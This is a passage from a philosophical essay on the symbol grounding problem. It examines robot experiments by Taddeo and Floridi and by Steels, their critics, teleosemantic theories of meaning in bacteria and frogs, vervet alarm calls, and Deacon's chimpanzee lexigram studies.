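The earliest robots in this account attach symbols to states haphazardly. Hebb's rule then strengthens whichever links a robot uses most. If a robot has used G1 three times for turning and G7 twice, the link to G1 is stronger, so the robot will tend to choose G1 next time. Each use strengthens the link further, until the robot always uses G1 for turning.

But Hebb's rule might itself be a bias that a programmer supplies. Taddeo and Floridi answer this with an evolutionary method called ELSA, in which each region of an environment holds a limited amount of energy. Agents with a useful feature get energy from their region and share it with any neighbours that have the same feature. If a region offers 12 units for some feature, three agents with that feature get 4 units each, and six get 2 each. ELSA doesn't use a fitness formula to rank the whole population.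 If some regions happen to favour robots that follow Hebb's rule, those robots will become common there.

In a simulation, though, a programmer decides which features get energy. That choice is very similar to writing a fitness formula, which Taddeo and Floridi criticized in Sun's proposal. They could reply that a natural environment might favour stable links without anyone arranging it. This is a reasonable hypothesis about how signalling evolved, but they don't test it. They offer the scenario only as one way robots could learn the rule, and say a possible way is all they need.

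The last stage is communication. Taddeo and Floridi imagine robots that feed and that hide from three kinds of predator. Some use a separate symbol for each predator, while others, whose second machines are coarser, use one symbol for all three. They play a guessing game much like the one Vogt's robots played. One robot produces a symbol, and another responds by opening its mouth or hiding. Robots that respond appropriately are more likely to survive, and they learn to link the symbol they heard with the state that goes with their response. The most useful symbols gradually spread. Having both kinds of robot is also meant to stop symbols from becoming ever more general, as when "turning" gives way to "moving".

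Taddeo and Floridi insist that each robot's symbols already have meanings before the game starts. The robots share symbols through the game, but the game doesn't ground them. If it did, the theory would be much closer to Wittgenstein's, and they think his kind of theory presupposes speakers who already have some grasp of meaning.

### Can the robot's symbols be wrong?

The philosopher Krystyna Bielecka considers this one of the best-developed attempts at a solution, but she argued in 2015 that it fails and breaches its authors' own condition. She finds the relationship between symbols and internal states far too loose and the account of action seriously defective. She also argues that the symbols are useless to the robot because they can't misrepresent anything.

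The relationship might be too loose to account for meaning. A washing machine could have one circuit that registers which way the drum is turning, and another that stores the code E3 whenever the drum turns in either direction. The drum's movement causes a state in the first circuit, and the second, coarser circuit links that state to an arbitrary symbol. If that is enough for meaning, then E3 means "turning" to the washing machine.

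The account of action is also very broad. Taddeo and Floridi treat what the first machine detects in its surroundings the same way as what it does, so detecting a dark corner gives rise to a meaning just as turning does. Since purposes don't matter, it is hard to distinguish an action from something that merely happens to the robot. If a person picks up FOTOC and rotates it to the left, and this puts the first machine in state −1, the theory gives no clear reason to deny that FOTOC has acted.

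The objection about misrepresentation is the most serious, because a symbol that can never be wrong doesn't seem to say anything about the world. Here are some ways in which FOTOC might appear to make a mistake:

- It turns right and produces G1, which it first used for a left turn. This isn't a mistake, because G1 means any turn.
- It starts to turn left to avoid a chair, but a fault makes it go straight ahead, and it produces G2. This isn't a mistake either, because the meaning comes from the action it performed and not from its goal.
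- Its wheels spin on a wet floor. The first machine enters state −1 and the second produces G1, but the robot hasn't turned.

In the last case, which an observer would call a mistake, G1 is correct if it means the internal state, because the robot is in that state. It is also correct if it means whatever causes the state, because it then means "turning, or spinning on a wet floor". Christiansen and Chater raised the same problem about people and shadows. Counting only dry floors wouldn't help, because that presupposes a purpose for the symbol, as choosing daylight does in their example.

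The second machine could also break down and produce G2 during a turn. That would violate the performing rule, but it counts as a malfunction only if the machine is supposed to follow the rule, which again assumes a purpose.

Hebb's rule only makes a robot consistent, so it doesn't provide a standard of correctness. If the robot had happened to use G7 more often than G1, it would have settled on G7 instead, and neither choice would have been more correct.

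Mistakes start to matter when the predators arrive, since a robot that opens its mouth when it should hide may not survive. But Taddeo and Floridi say the symbols are already grounded by then. The predator stage is the only part of their account that could make a symbol wrong, and the first in which the robots have any use for their symbols, yet Taddeo and Floridi consider it unnecessary for meaning. They could say instead that grounding happens at this stage, but then meaning would depend on what the symbols help the robots to do. That theory would be more plausible, and much closer to what Harnad said about people who learn to avoid toadstools, but it would no longer be free of purposes.

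### Müller's dilemma about goals

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that nothing can satisfy the zero semantical commitment condition, not even the design proposed alongside it for that purpose. He thinks an agent can't have meanings unless it has goals, because using a symbol involves the possibility of using it rightly or wrongly, and without goals nothing the agent does can count as success or failure.

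This creates a dilemma for FOTOC. If it has goals, either they are built in or somebody supplied them. Taddeo and Floridi had rejected both Kismet and Rosenstein and Cohen's robot because something built into each marked certain results as successes, and Müller agrees that those robots breach the condition. If FOTOC has no goals, it is no better off than a sunflower, which Taddeo and Floridi themselves say has no semantic resources. Müller asks what would then make the link between a state and a stored item a *symbol*.

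The second half of the dilemma is convincing, and it supports the objection about misrepresentation. The first half depends on whether giving a robot a goal amounts to giving it a meaning. Müller says that plants and single-celled organisms have goals but no semantics. If he is right, a goal could be one of the non-semantic capacities that the condition allows an agent to have from the start. His argument therefore shows that nothing can meet the condition if every built-in goal counts as a breach, but not that nothing can meet it as worded. Taddeo and Floridi often applied the stricter reading to other people's robots.

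They could escape the dilemma by allowing simple goals, and their remarks about sunflowers suggest that they should. But they would then have to reconsider some of their verdicts from 2005. The fact that Kismet acts to keep its internal drives within limits would no longer be a sufficient objection. The objection that Kismet's trainer already knows what "green" means would still hold, because the trainer's knowledge of language is clearly semantic.

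Neither Taddeo nor Floridi appears to have answered Müller or Bielecka directly. Floridi's later work sets a standard that FOTOC could not meet, and under which a robot could not ground its first symbols just by turning left. Floridi (2010), in *The Philosophy of Information as a Conceptual Framework*, described people as the only known beings that structure the world through meaning. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, distinguish three aspects of grounding: perceiving and acting, reliable causal connections to the world, and membership in a community whose members give one another reasons. They say that current robots fall far short because they process sensor data but lack the kind of experience people have. They leave open whether a much richer connection between sensing and acting could one day be enough.

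### Steels's claim that the problem has been solved

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, the AI researcher Luc Steels (2008) wrote that almost 25 years of philosophical debate had done little to clarify the problem, and that experiments with robots had now solved it.

Steels blames much of the confusion on the word "symbol". He uses *c-symbol* for a symbol in the computer scientist's sense, which in LISP is an address in memory that leads to a printed name and other stored information. He uses *m-symbol* for a symbol in the older sense used in philosophy and linguistics, which stands for something by convention. Chalmers makes a similar distinction between computational tokens and representations, though Steels adds that people use m-symbols to express whatever matters to them about a thing.

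Steels calls an m-symbol grounded if its user has a method for deciding which things it applies to. By that standard, the robot Shakey had grounded symbols in the early 1970s. It could carry out commands such as "go to the next room and approach the big pyramid standing in the corner". But its designers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should mean and programmed the methods themselves. Steels thinks Searle's argument makes sense only as an objection that computers can't generate their own semantics. He agrees with Taddeo and Floridi on this point and, like them, rules out supervised learning as a solution.

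His own robots learn from one another. The most advanced were humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, with cameras, microphones and hands. In one experiment, they played a game much like Vogt's, with coloured samples on a table instead of lights. The speaker picks a sample and says its word for a colour category that covers this sample and none of the others. If it has no such category, it creates one, and if it has no word for the category, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado" or "bolima". The hearer points to the sample that fits the category it has linked to that word. As in Vogt's game, both robots strengthen links that led to success and weaken those that failed.

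Each category is a region around a typical colour. Suppose the speaker has one category, which covers hues from 190 to 270 degrees on a colour wheel, and the samples are at 20, 200 and 240 degrees. To pick out the sample at 240, it needs a new, narrower category, because the old category also covers the sample at 200. If the table had held only one blue sample, the old category would have been enough. Researchers can therefore influence the robots' categories by choosing the samples, and Steels says a table of blues leads to very fine distinctions among blues.

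A population of 20 agents began with no words and no colour categories, and ended up succeeding almost every time at a game in which they used words to pick out one of three colour samples. Random guessing would succeed only a third of the time. Agents that practised without talking also learned to tell colours apart, but their categories differed much more from one agent to another. Playing the game therefore made the agents' categories more alike, as well as giving them words for those categories.

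This improves on Vogt's experiment, in which a computer compared the two robots' sensor readings to decide whether they were referring to the same light. In the game Steels describes, the hearer points and the speaker checks, so nothing outside the robots has to compare what they mean, as long as they can already recognize what another robot is pointing at.

Steels's game is also similar to the one Taddeo and Floridi imagined for their robots, and they cite him for it. Taddeo and Floridi think the robots must have meanings before they play, while Steels thinks they develop meanings by playing. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, offers some support for Taddeo and Floridi by agreeing with Coelho Mollo and Millière that adjusting usage between speakers doesn't by itself connect a representation to anything in the world. But Steels's robots also look at the samples and point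 to them, and a word succeeds only if it leads the hearer to the right sample.

The designers still supply the game itself. They write the script that sets when the robots speak and what they pay attention to, and they decide that the robots should cooperate. Steels accepts that a task is necessary, since he thinks meaning requires distinctions that matter for something the agent is doing. He also considers the basic machinery inborn, such as a memory that links words and categories in both directions.

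Müller objects that the programmers defined "communicative success", and asks who it is a success *for*. Suppose a programmer reversed the rule for adjusting links, so that robots strengthened links that failed and weakened links that worked. The robots would then keep words that led to the wrong sample. An observer would call this a disaster, but nothing in the robots would make it bad for them. After a talk by Steels, the neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller asked him what the agents gain by agreeing on their words. Steels answered that without agreement they would fail to communicate, which is true but doesn't explain why failing would be bad for them.

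An example from Steels shows what is missing. Monica, a four-year-old, drew a double-decker bus with windows that get bigger towards the front and a large conductor in the middle. Steels suggests that she made the front windows big because it is fun to sit there, and the conductor large because buying a ticket was an important event. He says that the problem is solved only if we understand, at least in principle, how individuals come to choose the meanings they find worthwhile. The colour game shows how agents can form categories that are useful for a task, but not how anything could be worthwhile to a robot in the way the front seat was to Monica. By this standard, his claim that the problem has been solved is premature.

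Müller also says that a model of lactation doesn't produce milk. This comparison is less persuasive, because a robot that points to the blue sample has really picked it out, not just simulated doing so.

### A strong demand and a weaker one

This dispute arises partly because people want different things from a solution. The *strong demand* is that an agent start with no meaning and receive none from outside. The *weaker demand* is that the agent itself form its symbols and correct them when they are wrong, whatever it started with.

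Two general arguments suggest that some systems can never meet the strong demand. In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, Müller (2009) considers the view that the mind is a digital computer. If it computes with meaningful symbols, it must have had meanings from the start. If it computes with meaningless ones, it has no thoughts about anything until its symbols are grounded, and he thinks that grounding them would require such thoughts. He concludes that a mind that is a digital computer must have inborn meanings. The argument is weakest in its claim that grounding requires prior thoughts. Steels's robots link words to colours by adjusting scores, a procedure that doesn't need to be about colours in advance. One could reply that such links aren't yet meanings, but the argument would then need a further account of what meaning requires.

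In *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding*, Liu (2025) uses a series of proofs inspired by Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems to argue that a purely symbolic system can't establish its own meanings. Liu also argues that adding a fixed, finite set of meanings leaves the system incomplete, and that connecting a symbol to a new meaning can't be an inference within the system. Liu concludes that grounding must be external, open-ended and non-algorithmic.

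The first part agrees with Harnad's example of the dictionary. But it doesn't follow that no algorithm can do the grounding, because an algorithm can do more than draw inferences from what a system already contains. When one of Steels's robots meets a colour it can't distinguish from the others, it follows a program to create a new category, which it doesn't deduce from its old ones. If such a link isn't grounding, it must be for some reason other than that an algorithm made it.

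The strong demand can't be a test of whether an agent's symbols have intrinsic meaning. A child might be born with a stripe detector, as Harnad suggested, and nobody would conclude that the child's word "stripes" is meaningless. The demand makes more sense when applied to the whole history of a species. Nothing on Earth once meant anything to anyone, and now people mean things by their words, so meaning must have arisen from something without it. Müller agrees that science can explain how a species developed meaning, but he thinks the condition rules out such explanations because they involve inborn traits. His reading seems too strict, since Taddeo and Floridi require a solution to involve evolution.

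The weaker demand is closer to what most people building robots have in mind. It also fits the forum post *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, which treats grounding as a practical goal that an algorithm can achieve to some extent. *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), a response to Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, likewise considers it essential that a robot can interact with the things its words are about. That requirement concerns what the robot can do, not whether it started with nothing semantic.

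The objection about misrepresentation applies mainly to the weaker demand. FOTOC on its own forms symbols but can't correct them, because they are never wrong. Steels's robots form and correct symbols without a teacher who already knows the words, so they come much closer to meeting that demand. But they lack their own standard of correctness. If every robot called green samples "bolima" and blue ones "wabado", a robot that did the reverse would be wrong only because the others differed from it and the programmers had made agreement the goal.

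Müller mentions one answer to this from Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues, who say that such robots have no desires because they have no life to lose. A robot that had to rely on other robots' words to find a charger before its battery ran out would come closer to having something to lose. A misleading word could stop it from working, whether or not anyone had written a rule for scoring the game.

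## How signals acquire meaning for living organisms

A bacterium is a good place to look for meaning in its simplest form because it can die and has an internal signal that steers it towards food. Nobody designed it to need food, whereas a robot has to find a charger only because a person gave it a battery.

### How a bacterium finds sugar

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, swims by rotating several long filaments. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and the cell runs in a nearly straight line for about a second. When some motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles briefly, then sets off in a new direction more or less at random. The cell can't steer, but it can put off its next tumble. It does this in four steps:

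1. Receptors on its surface detect sugar. The more sugar they detect, the less active an enzyme called CheA becomes inside the cell.
2. CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY, so rising sugar means that less CheY carries phosphate.
3. CheY with phosphate makes the motors more likely to turn clockwise. With less of it around, the cell tumbles less often and keeps going.
4. Over a few seconds, other enzymes reset the receptors' sensitivity. The cell therefore responds to changes in the amount of sugar, and in effect compares the present with a few seconds ago.

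Runs towards sugar last longer than runs away from it, so the cell gradually drifts up the gradient.

The internal signal is the level of CheY with phosphate attached. CheY doesn't resemble sugar, and it also carries signals about other chemicals. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* also swims towards D-fucose, which is similar to the sugar galactose but useless to the cell as food. An observer who takes a low level of the signal to mean "more food this way" would call this a mistake. But if a signal means whatever causes it, this one means "galactose or fucose", and the cell has made no mistake. Christiansen and Chater raised the same problem about people and shadows.

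Most philosophers who use biology to explain meaning rely on the idea of *biological function*. A trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait was selected or why it persists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is its function. A damaged heart still has that function even if it can't pump. If signals have functions, they can also fail to perform them, which might explain how a signal can be wrong. Theories of this kind are called *teleosemantic*.

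### Dretske's magnetic bacteria

The philosopher Fred Dretske began with the idea of one thing *indicating* another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, an event *R* indicates a condition *C* if, given suitable background conditions,

$$P(C \mid R) = 1$$

A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if it never rings otherwise. If squirrels began ringing doorbells because people had started making them out of nuts, the ringing would no longer indicate that someone is there. Indication can't be wrong, because a signal *R* doesn't indicate a condition *C* if *R* can occur without *C*. Dretske therefore proposed that *R* represents *C* if *R*'s function is to indicate *C*. Since things can fail to perform their functions, this seems to allow for mistakes.

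Dretske tested the proposal on aquatic bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The earth's magnetic field lines slope into the ground over most of the planet. Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* describes how swimming along these lines leads the bacteria down to the mud. They need the mud because oxygen is harmful to them. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up and die.

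Following the bar magnet is a mistake only if the function of the bacteria's internal magnets is to indicate where there is little oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working correctly, because the bar magnet has changed that direction. Natural selection doesn't settle which description is right, because the bacteria's ancestors found the low-oxygen mud by following the field.

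*Magnetic Misfits* (2006) reports that researchers had long seen magnetic bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere swim north in response to high oxygen in the laboratory, so the bacteria have some way of sensing oxygen too. Other bacteria in the same hemisphere swim south, which would normally take them up, so the usual explanation of what the magnets are for may not fit every species. But a second sense doesn't solve Dretske's problem, because a state that responds to both the magnetic field and oxygen might represent "magnetic north or a chemical sign of low oxygen", and then the bar magnet still causes no mistake.

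Dretske's first answer was that only creatures able to learn endless new ways of detecting a thing can represent the thing itself. But Barry Loewer pointed out that learning ends at death, so every creature has only finitely many ways of detecting a thing. The answer also rules out any inborn perception of distant objects. Dretske later stopped requiring learning for content in general, which left the original problem unsolved for bacteria.

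### Millikan and the users of a signal

Millikan (1995) argues in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the content of a signal depends on whoever or whatever uses it. When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come running. Coming feeds them only if there is food where she is, so the call means "there is food here". If there is none, the call is false. The call also directs the chicks to come. Millikan thinks that many simple signals describe and direct at once, so the chicks don't need to combine a belief about food with a desire to eat.

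A response can have a function even if it rarely succeeds. Millikan's example is the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. On her account, signals can therefore be false most of the time, whereas Dretske's definition of indication allows no exceptions while selection is taking place.

In *E. coli*, the motors use the signal from CheY. Delaying a tumble helped the cell's ancestors only when it led to something useful, so on Millikan's theory the signal is false when it leads the cell to fucose, which isn't useful to it. Magnetic bacteria need their internal magnets to point toward less oxygen, whether or not that direction is north, so the bar magnet causes a real mistake when it directs them toward more oxygen.

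The theory makes it hard to determine how much a signal's content includes. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things and usually catches a fly. For Millikan, the frog's visual signal means "frog food". But catching a fly does the frog little good if the fly carries a disease or a crow is nearby. Some critics argue that the content should then be something like "uninfected food with no crow about", which is far too specific. Stegmann (2009), in *A Consumer‐Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals*, also argues that many animals don't cooperate in the way the theory requires of senders and receivers. Hens and chicks both benefit from the food call, but a sender may also gain by misleading a receiver.

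Karen Neander's theory gives the frog's visual signal a different content, based on what the visual system was selected to respond to. A frog's eyes can't detect nutrients, so natural selection can't have favoured frogs whose eyes responded to them. On her theory, the signal therefore means "something small, dark and moving".

| What the frog snaps at | If the signal means "frog food" | If it means "small, dark, moving thing" |
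|---|---|---|
| A fly | correct | correct |
| A small dark pellet | mistake | correct |
| An experimenter's hand, after damage to the frog's brain | mistake | mistake |

Both theories allow mistakes, but they disagree about whether snapping at the pellet is one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this showed that function can't determine content, because snapping at flies and snapping at small dark things were equally useful if the two always went together. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, which is why the heart's function is to pump and not to thump. But in the frog's case, being a fly and being small and dark were both causes, because the frog got its food by responding to small dark things. Neander and Millikan identify the content with different parts of this causal chain. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the many proposed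 solutions is convincing.

Perhaps a frog's signal doesn't have one exact content. Daniel Dennett accepts this, and David Papineau accepts it for creatures without separate beliefs and desires. The view is reasonable for frogs, which do the same thing whether the signal means "small and dark" or "edible". It is much less plausible for people, who can believe that something is small and dark while doubting that it is edible.

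### Information an organism needs to survive

Dretske, Millikan and Neander all explain meaning by looking to the past. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) instead considers how information affects a system's future. It defines *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to continue existing. "Information" here means statistical correlation, measured in bits.

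To find out how much of it is semantic, they scramble some of the correlation between system and environment and see whether the system does worse. They measure how well it holds together by its *viability*:

$$V = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the system will be in state *x* after some chosen time. *V* is the negative of the Shannon entropy. It is relatively high for a living body, which stays within a small range of states, and much lower for a dead one, which can decay in many ways.

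One of their examples is a bird that hides food for the winter. Suppose each bird has hidden its food under one of four equally likely trees and has time to search under only one. It remembers the tree, which is 2 bits of information, and whether the flowers nearby were red or white, which is another bit. To simplify the calculation, we can treat all living birds as in the same state and the dead ones as spread evenly over eight states of decay.

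With their memories intact, all the birds survive, and *V* is 0. If we scramble everything, each bird has a one in four chance of finding its food. The probability of being alive is then 1/4, and each state of decay has a probability of 3/32:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 \tfrac{1}{4} + 8 \times \tfrac{3}{32}\log_2 \tfrac{3}{32} \approx -3.06$$

If we scramble only the colour of the flowers, *V* stays at 0. So 2 of the 3 bits are semantic information and the other is meaningless in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's terms.

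A rock has almost no semantic information, since moving it to another field hardly affects how long it lasts. The same is true of a hurricane moved to another place with warm water and cool air. The definition therefore distinguishes a bird from a hurricane without anyone assigning a goal to either.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account has more trouble with error. It allows information to have negative value, as it would for a mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away, but this is a fault in the bacterium's general behavior rather than a mistake on a particular occasion. They define the content of a state as the probabilities of the conditions it goes with, once meaningless correlations are removed. If squirrels steal a tenth of the food, a bird's memory of the third tree has the content "food there with 90% probability, gone with 10%". The memory isn't false when the food has been stolen,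 because its content already includes that possibility.

Survival may also be too narrow a standard. A honeybee that detects a bear at the hive and stings it will die, so the information has negative value for the bee, even though it seems as meaningful as anything a bee can know. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition lets the researcher treat the whole colony as the system instead, but then the amount of meaning depends on which system the researcher chooses. They suggest choosing the system that maximizes the measures of semantic information, which would make the choice less arbitrary.

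### Does meaning need a history?

These approaches also disagree about a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, in which a chance collision of particles produces Swampman, an exact copy of him. Swampman talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But Swampman's parts weren't selected for anything, so on most teleosemantic theories they have no functions and Swampman has no thoughts about anything. On Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, Swampman acquires semantic information as soon as it sees an approaching car and avoids it.

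Dretske defended the historical view with another example. A storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a copy of his old car, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't respond to the fuel. He says the gauge isn't broken, because nobody designed it to do anything. That seems right about the car but less convincing about Swampman, who may have experiences. If Swampman has a sensation of red, presumably something seems red to Swampman, and this already looks like a thought about something. Millikan and Neander reply that we can't determine what thoughts are from intuitions about Swampman, just as people in 1700 couldn't have determined from their intuitions whether water was H₂O.

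On a strictly historical theory, the signal from a new kind of receptor means nothing in the first bacterium that has it, even if the signal steers the cell to food exactly as it will in later generations. This is hard to accept if we want meaning to explain what the cell does now. But it is also hard to explain why swimming towards fucose is a mistake without appealing to history.

### When a molecule is a message

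Biologists routinely describe a cell's genes as messages. In *How Does a Molecule Become a Message?*, the physicist Howard Pattee (1969) argued that a molecule becomes a message only within a larger system of constraints, which he called a "language", and not because of its own shape or behaviour. A molecule that switches on a gene carries the simplest possible message, "turn on", but outside the cell there is nothing for it to turn on. Pattee compared these constraints to stoplights, which make sense only because there is traffic.

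Pattee holds that the origin of messages is inseparable from the origin of arbitrary rules. The genetic code seems to be a set of such rules. A cell copies a gene into RNA, whose chemical letters work in groups of three called *codons*. The codon GCU, for example, adds the amino acid alanine to a protein. An adapter molecule connects the two, with one end that matches the codon and another that carries the alanine. Enzymes load each kind of adapter with its amino acid.

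In 1962 François Chapeville and colleagues loaded an adapter with the amino acid cysteine and then chemically changed the cysteine into alanine. The protein-making machinery put alanine wherever the codons specified cysteine. The codons had matched the adapter regardless of which amino acid it carried, so different adapters would give a different code.

In 1969, Pattee thought the limited evidence favoured Francis Crick's "frozen accident" theory, which implies that almost any other genetic code would have worked. Biologists have since found variant codes. In human mitochondria, for example, the codon UGA adds an amino acid, while elsewhere in the cell it normally ends the protein. However, the standard code limits the damage from single-letter errors better than most alternatives, so it may not be entirely an accident.

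Arbitrariness isn't enough for intrinsic meaning, because the labels in a LISP program are arbitrary too. *How Molecules Became Signs*, a work in *biosemiotics* (the study of signs in living things), emphasizes that DNA outside a cell is just a molecular structure, and that it can be about something only if a suitable process interprets it. Pattee later said that natural selection generates the meaning in DNA, but *Life and Reference* objects that this still doesn't explain how physical constraints became control by signs.

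In Millikan's terms, if a codon has meaning, it is more like an instruction than a description. The cell can fail to carry it out, as in Chapeville's experiment. If a mutation changes GCU to GUU, the cell adds valine instead of alanine, and the protein may not work, but it would be odd to call GUU false.

Some philosophers think any talk of meaning in cells is a metaphor. We can describe everything *E. coli* does in terms of receptors, phosphate and motors, without mentioning messages. Tyler Burge argues that such organisms only register information. In his view, representation begins with perception that keeps track of a thing while the stimulation from it changes, as when a person walking away still looks the same size.

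The chemical description doesn't explain why reaching fucose counts as a failure, so we also need the idea of function. But function isn't enough for meaning, because a heart has the function of pumping blood and isn't about blood. The signal in *E. coli* is a better candidate, because the cell depends on it to match something outside itself. Whether to call this "meaning" is partly a choice of words. The more important limitation is that the bacterium can do little with its signal beyond delaying a tumble, and can't use it to tell another bacterium about the sugar.

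### Alarm calls

Vervet monkeys warn each other of danger with different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear a leopard alarm, they tend to run into trees, where leopards have trouble catching them. An eagle alarm makes them look up or run into bushes, and a snake alarm makes them look down.

The calls might not have caused these reactions, because the listeners might have seen the predators for themselves. To find out, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980), in *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, hid a loudspeaker near wild vervets in Kenya and played recorded alarms when no predators were around. They filmed the monkeys for ten seconds before and after each call, in 88 trials. The results for monkeys on the ground show the number of trials in which at least one monkey gave each response:

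| Alarm | Trials | Ran into a tree | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

Many researchers at the time thought animal calls expressed only how excited or frightened the caller was. If so, a call's length and loudness should have changed its effect. Seyfarth and colleagues used long and short versions of each call, and in a second set of trials made the three kinds equally loud. The monkeys' main responses still depended on the kind of call. The differences in the table are tendencies, though, and in more than half of the leopard trials no monkey ran into a tree.

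Young vervets seem to make mistakes in their alarm calls. Adults gave eagle alarms mostly to martial eagles, which hunt them, but infants also gave them to pigeons and even to falling leaves. The infants' calls still followed a pattern, with eagle alarms mainly for birds and leopard alarms mainly for mammals on the ground. As they grew up, they narrowed each call to the dangerous species. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies Millikan's theory to such calls. On this theory, the content of a call is the circumstance in which the listeners' response would help them survive, so an eagle alarm given for a leaf is false.

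Later work has made the calls look less like words. Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015), in *Vervets revisited*, confirmed that the three alarms differ clearly in sound, but vervets also give similar calls during fights. *Primate vocal production and the riddle of language evolution* explains that a statistical method assigned 98.7% of female calls to the right predator, but the analysis left out calls from fights. Vervets "chutter" at both snakes and rival groups, so listeners may need more than the sound to tell what is happening. Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, report that the response to an alarm also depends on context.

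Fischer, reviewing forty years of this research, concludes that primates learned to understand sounds flexibly before they could produce them flexibly. When researchers flew a drone over green monkeys, close relatives of vervets, the monkeys gave an alarm very similar to the vervets' eagle call, though their own species wasn't known to have one. They soon learned to search the sky when they heard the drone's sound. They could learn what a new sound meant, but the call they gave seems to have been inherited. Snowdon adds that researchers have found clear evidence of calls for particular predators in only a few other species.

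### From index to symbol

An eagle alarm doesn't resemble an eagle, so it has the arbitrariness of a symbol. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has a stricter definition, which builds on Peirce's three kinds of sign:

- An *icon* refers by resemblance, as a portrait does.
- An *index* refers because it regularly occurs with something. A windsock shows the direction of the wind in this way.
- A *symbol*, for Deacon, refers to things partly through its relations to other symbols.

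*Excerpts from Terrence Deacon `The Symbolic Species'* (Port, 1999), a collection of passages from Deacon's 1997 book, describes a rat that hears the word "food" whenever food drops into its tray. The sound becomes an index of food, and if the food stops coming, the rat eventually forgets the connection. People remember the word "unicorn" without ever meeting one because of its relations to words such as "horse" and "horn". By this standard, vervet alarms are indices, because each works separately. The leopard alarm would be just as useful if vervets had no alarm for snakes.

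Deacon's main evidence that an animal can move from indices to symbols comes from two chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues taught them to ask for food by pressing *lexigrams*, keys marked with abstract shapes. Of the first six lexigrams, two stood for solid foods and two for drinks. The other two were "give", which worked only with the foods, and "pour", which worked only with the drinks. Six lexigrams make 30 ordered pairs, and only four were correct.

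The chimpanzees learned each correct pair separately, but when all six keys were available they still produced wrong combinations. *Emerging Symbols* describes them as having learned indices at this stage, since they paired a noun with a verb because the two had appeared together. The researchers then spent thousands of trials training them not to use the wrong pairs. After this, when Sherman and Austin learned lexigrams for new foods and drinks, they combined them with the right verb at once or after a few errors. Deacon thinks they had stopped memorizing pairs and had learned how the lexigrams were related as a system.

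A later experiment counts against the simpler explanation that the chimpanzees divided the things themselves into solids and liquids and linked each group to a key, without learning any relations between lexigrams. Sherman, Austin and a third chimpanzee, Lana, learned to sort objects into foods and tools, and then to label some of them with a lexigram for each group. Sherman and Austin could also label new objects correctly. Lana, who had learned her lexigrams mainly as separate pairs, could sort the new objects but not label them, so having the categories wasn't enough.

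Even so, this evidence comes from very few animals, and not everyone accepts Deacon's interpretation. According to Atkin's *Icon, Index, and Symbol*, chimpanzees' use of symbols never rises above the level of an index.

Deacon argues that symbols refer through other symbols, while earlier links to the world remain in the background. Those links are his answer to the problem of the Chinese-Chinese dictionary, in which symbols are defined only by other symbols. Sherman and Austin, for example, had already connected their lexigrams with food before they learned how the lexigrams were related. This is close to Harnad's proposal, in which "zebra" depends on words that the system has already connected to what it sees. But Deacon thinks a sound paired with an object isn't yet a symbol, however reliable the pairing is.

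### Would an organism meet the condition?

Taddeo and Floridi's zero semantical commitment condition rules out both innate meanings and meanings supplied from outside. *E. coli* satisfies the second part, because nobody who understood symbols designed its receptors or its need for sugar.

A new cell inherits working receptors, CheY and motors. On Millikan's theory, the inherited connection between receptor and motor gives the cell's signals their content. If she is right, the signals already have content when the parent cell divides, so the new cell fails the condition against inborn meanings. The condition does allow an inborn capacity to sense things, and a receptor could be seen as only that, but the cell also inherits the receptor's connection to the motor.

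Vervets fail the condition more clearly. Infant vervets seem to inherit the alarm calls, along with a rough idea of what to use each one for. If a programmer built the same three calls and categories into a robot, Taddeo and Floridi would say that the programmer had supplied the meanings. Swampman would pass, because on a teleosemantic theory it starts with no meanings and nobody gives it any. This is another reason, besides the child born with a stripe detector, not to use the condition to test individuals.

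The condition makes more sense for a whole line of descent, and a teleosemantic theory offers an account of how a lineage could meet it. The functions it relies on must not depend on anything that already has meaning. Natural selection satisfies this requirement, because cells with poor receptors leave fewer descendants whether or not anything represents that as a failure. The account also needs Müller's assumption that single-celled organisms can have goals without having meanings. There may not have been a first message, since Pattee thinks levels of control are always blurred at their origin.

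Sherman and Austin are a mixed case. Their trainers decided which lexigram went with which food and when the chimpanzees were right, as Kismet's trainer did with "green". That breaks the rule against outside help, although the trainers didn't supply the chimpanzees' appetite. Children also learn most of their words from people who already know what the words mean, so a strict reading of the rule would exclude most of human language.

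## How words acquire meaning for people

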